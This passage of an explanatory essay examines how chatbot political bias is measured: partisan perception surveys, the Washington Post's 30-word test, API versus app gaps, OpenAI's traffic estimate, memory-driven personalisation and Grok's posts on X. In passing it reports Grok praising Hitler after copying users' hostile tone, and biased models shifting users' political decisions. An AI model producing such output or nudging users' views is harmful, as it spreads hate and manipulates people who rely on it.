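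The number of judgements makes these scores look more precise than they are. The judgements cover only 30 questions and 24 models, or about 720 question-model pairs. Recruiting another 10,000 people would not help if the 30 questions were a poor sample of what users ask.

When the researchers repeated the study with the major models available in late summer 2025, participants rated Grok the furthest left. This is surprising, given Musk's views and the rightward lean that the Swedish team later found. One possible explanation comes from the New York Times experiment, where Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered political questions much as ChatGPT did. A study that reached Grok through the API might therefore have tested a more left-leaning version than the one on X.

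### Whether partisanship explains the ratings

Partisans tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against their own side. Psychologists described this pattern, the hostile media effect, in 1985, and it is an objection to any study that asks partisans to judge slant. It cannot fully explain these results, because Democrats mostly saw a left slant in the answers, as Republicans did, while the effect alone would have led Democrats to see a right slant.

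Suppose Republicans give a model an average score of −0.20 and Democrats give it −0.06, where negative scores mean a slant to the left. If party loyalty accounts for the whole gap and shifts each group's score by 0.07 in opposite directions, both groups would have given −0.13 without it. Loyalty can therefore explain why Republicans see more slant than Democrats do, but not why Democrats see any slant to the left. If anything, loyalty would make Democrats understate the slant.

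The effect may also explain how two of the eight companies' models could be neutral on average when Democrats saw a slant in seven companies' models and Republicans saw one in all eight. At least one of those two must have looked slanted to both parties, which could happen if Republicans thought it leaned left and Democrats thought it leaned right. Harrison does not report which way each party thought the models leaned.

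Members of both parties could still agree because they share an expectation. Someone who has seen the screenshots of the Trump poem or the Black Vikings may expect every chatbot to lean left and judge its answers accordingly. But that expectation can't explain why participants placed OpenAI's models so much further left than Google's, because they didn't know which model they were reading.

A Democrat may also label an answer Democratic because she recognises her own side's arguments, without considering it unfair. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure whether people approve of an answer instead of which way it leans, using 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. Approval is probably closer to what companies need to know, because both sides may consider an answer fair even if they recognise it as left-leaning.

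### Telling a model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried instructing the models to be neutral. Participants then saw less left slant, especially if they were Republicans, and reported more satisfaction, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They also said they trusted these answers more. The researchers changed the instruction themselves, so this is good evidence that the change caused the improvement.

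It is less clear what the participants were responding to. The neutral answers contained more words and phrases such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration". A model could add these without changing which arguments it gives or how well it makes them. To find out which mattered, the researchers could have added the cautious phrases to one set of answers and the missing arguments to another.

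Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted. He concludes that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. The finding is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may call an answer slanted simply because they dislike it.

Chatbots can also be too neutral. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more, and Gemini's answer left the decision to each individual. Hall uses this example to argue that a model should set out competing views when a question turns on values and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He also told Harrison that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, and that there was "no clean solution". In Hindi (2026), *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Ceren Budak of the University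 of Michigan makes the more modest request that companies make clear what values their models have.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Washington Post reused the researchers' questions in June 2026 for the test in which ChatGPT's model was so one-sided. Six models answered in 30 words, with personalisation turned off. A reporter, rather than the public, judged the answers, recording whether each included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also checked that the models answered consistently, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (2026).

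| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "conservative principles", but half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, which is less of a concern because OpenAI's model did not do well.

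Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer. Grok did so in only about a quarter of its answers, about half as often as Claude, and otherwise picked one side, choosing the left slightly more often than the right. Someone who asks Grok a single question will probably get a one-sided reply.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok's answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's position, and takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. But Grok gave about ten exclusively right-leaning answers, and some were bound to match Musk's opinions.

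Westwood told the Post that chatbots were not giving "a truly neutral representation of really nuanced policy debates", according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). But hardly anyone could represent a nuanced debate in 30 words, and at that length a model that would normally give one side more space may leave out the other.

An independent replication got a similar figure for GPT-5.5 with the Post's instructions, but the share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions, which also told the model to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. Claude's share fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%. A language model graded these answers, but it had agreed with the Post's reporter on 178 of the original 180 labels, so the grading probably doesn't explain the difference.

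The format therefore explains much of the Post's 80%, and may explain why an earlier GPT model wrote mostly balanced texts in the Swedish study, but it doesn't explain all of the lean. Under stricter grading, based partly on whether an answer favored one side's arguments, about 73% of GPT-5.5's longer answers on mainstream disputes still favored the left to some degree. The Post's method would have counted many of these answers as balanced because they mentioned both sides.

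When the questions were used in May 2025 and again in June 2026, OpenAI's models were the most left-leaning and Google's the least. The public considered DeepSeek neutral in 2025, but it gave mostly left-only answers in the Post's test. DeepSeek's models had changed between the two tests, as had the length of the answers and the method of judging them.

### When the evidence favours one side

Some of the questions were hard to answer in a neutral-looking way. One asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach or whether academic freedom should prevail. A conservative who wants voters to have some say over public universities is unlikely to say he opposes academic freedom, so the wording favours the answer that the test counts as left-leaning. Another asked whether to conquer new territory for its resources, and many Republicans would reject the answer that the test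 counts as right-leaning. When the replication left out questions where one side had so little support, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to about 16%.

The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. The point about science is stronger, since people who disagree about politics often disagree about which rights are universal, but it doesn't cover every case. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans support. Research can help show whether executions deter murder, but not whether the state should carry them out.

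Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve conflicts of values that facts cannot resolve, and that supporters of both parties saw the slant. This defence works well for the death penalty but less well for tariffs, where economists can measure who pays. Hall accepts that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a right one can seem slanted. He planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and suspected that people might see bias even in a purely factual tone.

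Readers can also miss slant that is there, so an answer that misled everyone equally would score well in a study of perceived slant. Someone who knows little about a subject will not notice that an answer has left out the best argument against it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people discussed unfamiliar political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without being told which, and the biased models could change what they decided. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that even biases nobody had asked the model to include influenced readers' opinions.

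### Why companies should care what users perceive

Hall argues that companies should not mark their own work, and that the public is unlikely to trust them if they do. He and his colleagues also found that language models' ratings of political bias often differed from those of ordinary Americans. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, whose models were in the study, on what he describes as unrelated matters.)

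He hopes companies will regularly survey small groups of users and train models to predict their ratings, since surveys of 10,000 people cost too much to repeat for every new model. These predictions were not yet accurate in 2025, and they would need updating as politics changed. A chatbot tuned to seem neutral to Americans might also seem right-wing to Swedes.

Perceived bias affects how people respond to a chatbot. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, researchers warned some participants about possible political bias before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The strongest warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive. If chatbots can correct false beliefs, people who think chatbots are politically biased will benefit less, whether or not they are right.

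Perceived slant is much less closely linked to trust in a company. Republicans saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, yet in a May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026) they rated OpenAI's reputation 12 points higher than Democrats did. In 2024 the gap was one point. Opinions of AI companies may now depend more on the companies' relations with the Trump administration, or on feelings about AI in general, than on what their chatbots write about political issues such as tariffs.

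## Measurements of chatbots in actual use

People who rate chatbot answers for slant see only what researchers show them, usually answers collected through the API to questions the researchers wrote. Some researchers examine the products more directly by logging in to chatbots as a user would, running tests in people's own accounts, or analysing records of real conversations.

### What tests through the API miss

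Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved differently on its website and through the API. They used API models that OpenAI offers specifically for evaluating the website's behaviour, so any gap should have been small. Another language model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories for 20 turns, and research assistants copied its messages into the website and the replies back out by hand. The study included 56 conversations, 14 for each combination of model and access route (website or API). GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API.

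The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately about individual replies (r = .41). In August 2025, GPT-5's replies through the API showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin under the same model name. Still, despite the study's limits, this change is a serious problem for anyone who cites an old API result.

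Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface, within seconds of each other and with memory off. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The nine tests included one for social stereotypes and one for sycophancy, but none for political slant. Some of the gap may come from the companies running slightly different models on their websites, since they don't disclose exactly which version answers each question.

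The researchers then added publicly circulating system prompts to their API requests, which changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. Anthropic's even-handedness test and The New York Times' experiment on Grok used the same technique. It is still a good way to compare prompts, as the Times did, but the answers may differ from those that users of the product received.

There is no standard correction for the gap either. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires by both routes and found that their answers were less hostile through the API, but in Kirgis and colleagues' study GPT-4o behaved worse through the API.

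### OpenAI's estimate from real traffic

OpenAI holds the records of what ChatGPT wrote, so it can study real replies instead of imitating them. In October 2025, it applied the grading method from its test of charged questions, which covers five kinds of bias, to what it called a representative sample of real traffic. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies show signs of political bias. No outsider could have made this measurement, which covers the questions people really ask.

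OpenAI did not say how many replies it sampled. To be 95% confident that the true rate of biased replies was below 0.01%, it would have needed about 30,000 replies if the grader found none biased, or about 105,000 if it found five. OpenAI could easily have collected that many, but readers cannot check whether it did.

OpenAI did not publish an error rate for its grader, GPT-5. If the grader missed half of the biased replies, the true rate would be twice the estimate. Wrongly flagging fair replies would matter even more, because biased replies are so rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one fair reply in 1,000 would produce an estimate of 0.1% for a chatbot that gave no biased replies.

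OpenAI also did not say how high a reply had to score to count as biased. Even the company's own sample answers scored above zero on its strict scale. If every score above zero had counted, the total would probably have included a large share of ordinary political replies and been well above 0.01%. OpenAI presumably used a higher cut-off, and a different one could have changed the estimate considerably.

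OpenAI also left web search out of the evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources, and it did not say whether the sample of real traffic included replies that used search. Questions about candidates and current events often require a search, and the omission matters more now that many people search with ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, though OpenAI did not explain how it compared them.

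The grader also scored each reply separately, so it could penalise a refusal to write about Trump, but it could not detect that the poem one user received about Trump was shorter and less warm than the poem another user received about Biden.

### What a rate of 0.01% allows

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each message gets one reply, a 0.01% rate would mean up to 250,000 replies a day with signs of political bias. If one in 10,000 of those were posted on social media, 25 genuine new screenshots would appear every day.

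OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer daily count, but traffic has probably grown. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and Free Press Journal puts its active users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the two user counts are comparable and messages per user merely stayed the same, the limit would now be about 430,000 replies a day.

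The second calculation estimates the share of political replies that could be biased. If 2% of messages were political, ChatGPT would write 50 million political replies a day. If all 250,000 biased replies were among them, they would make up 0.5% of political replies.

Estimates of how much chatbot use is political vary widely. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data from Anthropic and found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million public chat logs and found political content in 3.9%, using a broad definition that includes asking for help with a complaint to a government agency. Neither source measured ChatGPT's overall traffic, but their figures suggest a plausible range for its political share.

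| Political share of messages | Political replies a day | Highest share of them that could be biased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude users) | 12.5 million | 2% |
| 2% (assumed) | 50 million | 0.5% |
| 3.9% (public chat logs) | 97.5 million | 0.26% |

These upper limits are low, but most political messages give a chatbot little opportunity to be biased. Zu found that people asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions, and OpenAI found bias mainly on charged questions. If a tenth of political messages were charged and all the bias occurred in replies to them, the 0.5% in the middle row would become 5% of those replies.

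This helps explain why OpenAI's estimate is much lower than the figures from other tests. In the replication of The Washington Post's test, 34% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, even without the Post's instructions. The replication tested a later model, used only contested policy questions, and counted any answer that left out the other side. OpenAI's sample included everything people asked, and its cut-off for bias was probably stricter. The 34% figure is therefore more useful for understanding how ChatGPT handles an argument about a topic like gun control.

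The rate of bias may also rise around elections. In states that held primaries in May 2026, the political share of Claude conversations grew by about 20%. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, while messages from other countries did not. If such messages produce more biased replies, an estimate from a politically quiet month will be too low for election week.

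### Princeton's audit of people's own accounts

A rate for all users cannot show whether ChatGPT treats Democrats and Republicans differently. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested for such a difference in the last four days before the November 2026 midterms. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts and recorded the replies. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, for example as someone in Texas who cared most about the cost of living.

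The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, to separate the effect of memory from chance variation. The researchers measured how much the slant differed between answers with and without memory, then subtracted how much it differed between answers under the same setting. Two LLM graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant without knowing which answers had used memory.

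With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The average could come from every answer moving by a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, which hardly anyone would notice, or from one answer in thirty moving by three points. In the second case, most people would see no change, but a few would see something like the recommendation that the Michigan Democrat received.

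Moving towards the user's party sometimes made an answer less slanted. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for, the answer favoured the Democratic side by 1.5 points with memory off and scored zero with memory on.

Two of the 576 voting-advice answers were outright endorsements, and both came with memory on. This suggests that memory may make endorsements more likely, but if half of the answers used memory and it had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that both endorsements came with memory on.

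The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change as they refine their methods. People who agree to install such an extension may not be typical users. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often still access the user's full name and approximate location. If ChatGPT adapts its answers to those details, the study underestimates how personalised the answers are.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested memory in a more controlled way, by giving invented memories about the user to AI agents built on six models. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources the agents cited shifted to the right. This was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The shift was statistically significant for only two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A memory identifying the user as a Democrat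 had a smaller effect, possibly because the sources already leaned left.

The Princeton team found no substantial difference in sources. Real memories may rarely state a person's party outright, and weaker hints seem to matter less. An invented memory that gave only an occupation, such as college professor or real estate broker, had no significant effect on the balance of sources.

### Why a million tweets missed Grok's antisemitic posts

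Grok's replies on X are public, so researchers can study them without a company's permission or access to anyone's account. Migliarini and colleagues collected 1,098,394 tweets from 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Their software flagged 366 (0.09%) of Grok's replies in the sample as toxic. It classified 150 of them as obscene and 63 as insults. It classified none as identity attacks, meaning attacks on people for belonging to a group, although the period includes July 8, when Grok praised Hitler and mocked Jewish surnames.

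Deletion is the simplest explanation. xAI began removing the posts the same day, and the researchers warn that the worst failures may have disappeared before they could collect them, so they call their toxicity rate a lower bound. To protect users' privacy, they published only the tweets' ID numbers. Anyone who wants to check the classifications has to download the text from X again, which is impossible for deleted posts.

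The researchers also sampled only about 150 conversations from every six-hour period in July and the first week of August, while they adjusted their software, compared with up to 300 in most months. The 16 hours of the Grok incident would therefore have contributed only about 400 conversations. If one in 1,000 of Grok's conversations during those hours contained an antisemitic reply, a random sample of 400 would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing them all. If the proportion was one in 100, the sample would almost certainly have included some, unless xAI had already deleted them.

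Even a post in the sample might not have counted as an identity attack. When a reply scored above 0.90 for general toxicity, the software checked it against specific categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one that fitted. Identity attack came last, after insult, so a reply insulting Jews could have counted only as an insult. Some of the antisemitic posts may not have been flagged at all, because a phrase like "Every damn time" contains no slur or threat, and its meaning depends on knowing how antisemites use it.

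For July 8, screenshots and quotations in the press are a better record than the largest public dataset. The 0.09% figure is more useful as a minimum estimate of Grok's ordinary rudeness over seven months. It does not measure political bias, because Grok could politely favour one party in every reply without raising its toxicity score.

The flagged replies offer some indirect evidence about the cause of the July posts. Three people read all 366 replies and found that the user had typically told Grok to play a character or had written in a hostile tone that Grok copied. xAI blamed the antisemitic July posts on an instruction to match the tone of a thread, and Grok apparently copied users' tone in a milder form at other times.

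### Partisan differences in Grok's fact-checks

Users' most common request to Grok in the six months after its integration into X was to check whether a post was true, according to the news site Indicator. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

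Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both Musk's Grok and a rival bot were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or the judgements of ordinary people found the same difference, so Republican accounts may have posted more false claims. A Republican could therefore easily collect screenshots of Grok contradicting his side even if Grok was not biased against him. The pattern is also hard to attribute to one company's politics, because both bots produced it.

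Neither point rules out bias. Users chose which posts to check, and they may have picked the most doubtful claims by Republicans but more ordinary ones by Democrats. The two bots may also make some of the same errors. A better test would take posts that human fact-checkers consider accurate and count how often Grok rejects those from each party. The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on only 100 posts, which is too few to measure this precisely.

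On those 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, so a user who disliked one bot's verdict had a reasonable chance of getting a different one from the other. On 13.6% of the posts that both rated, one bot called a claim true and the other called it false.

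Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A study that used only the API would have overstated the reliability of the version that X users were consulting.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.
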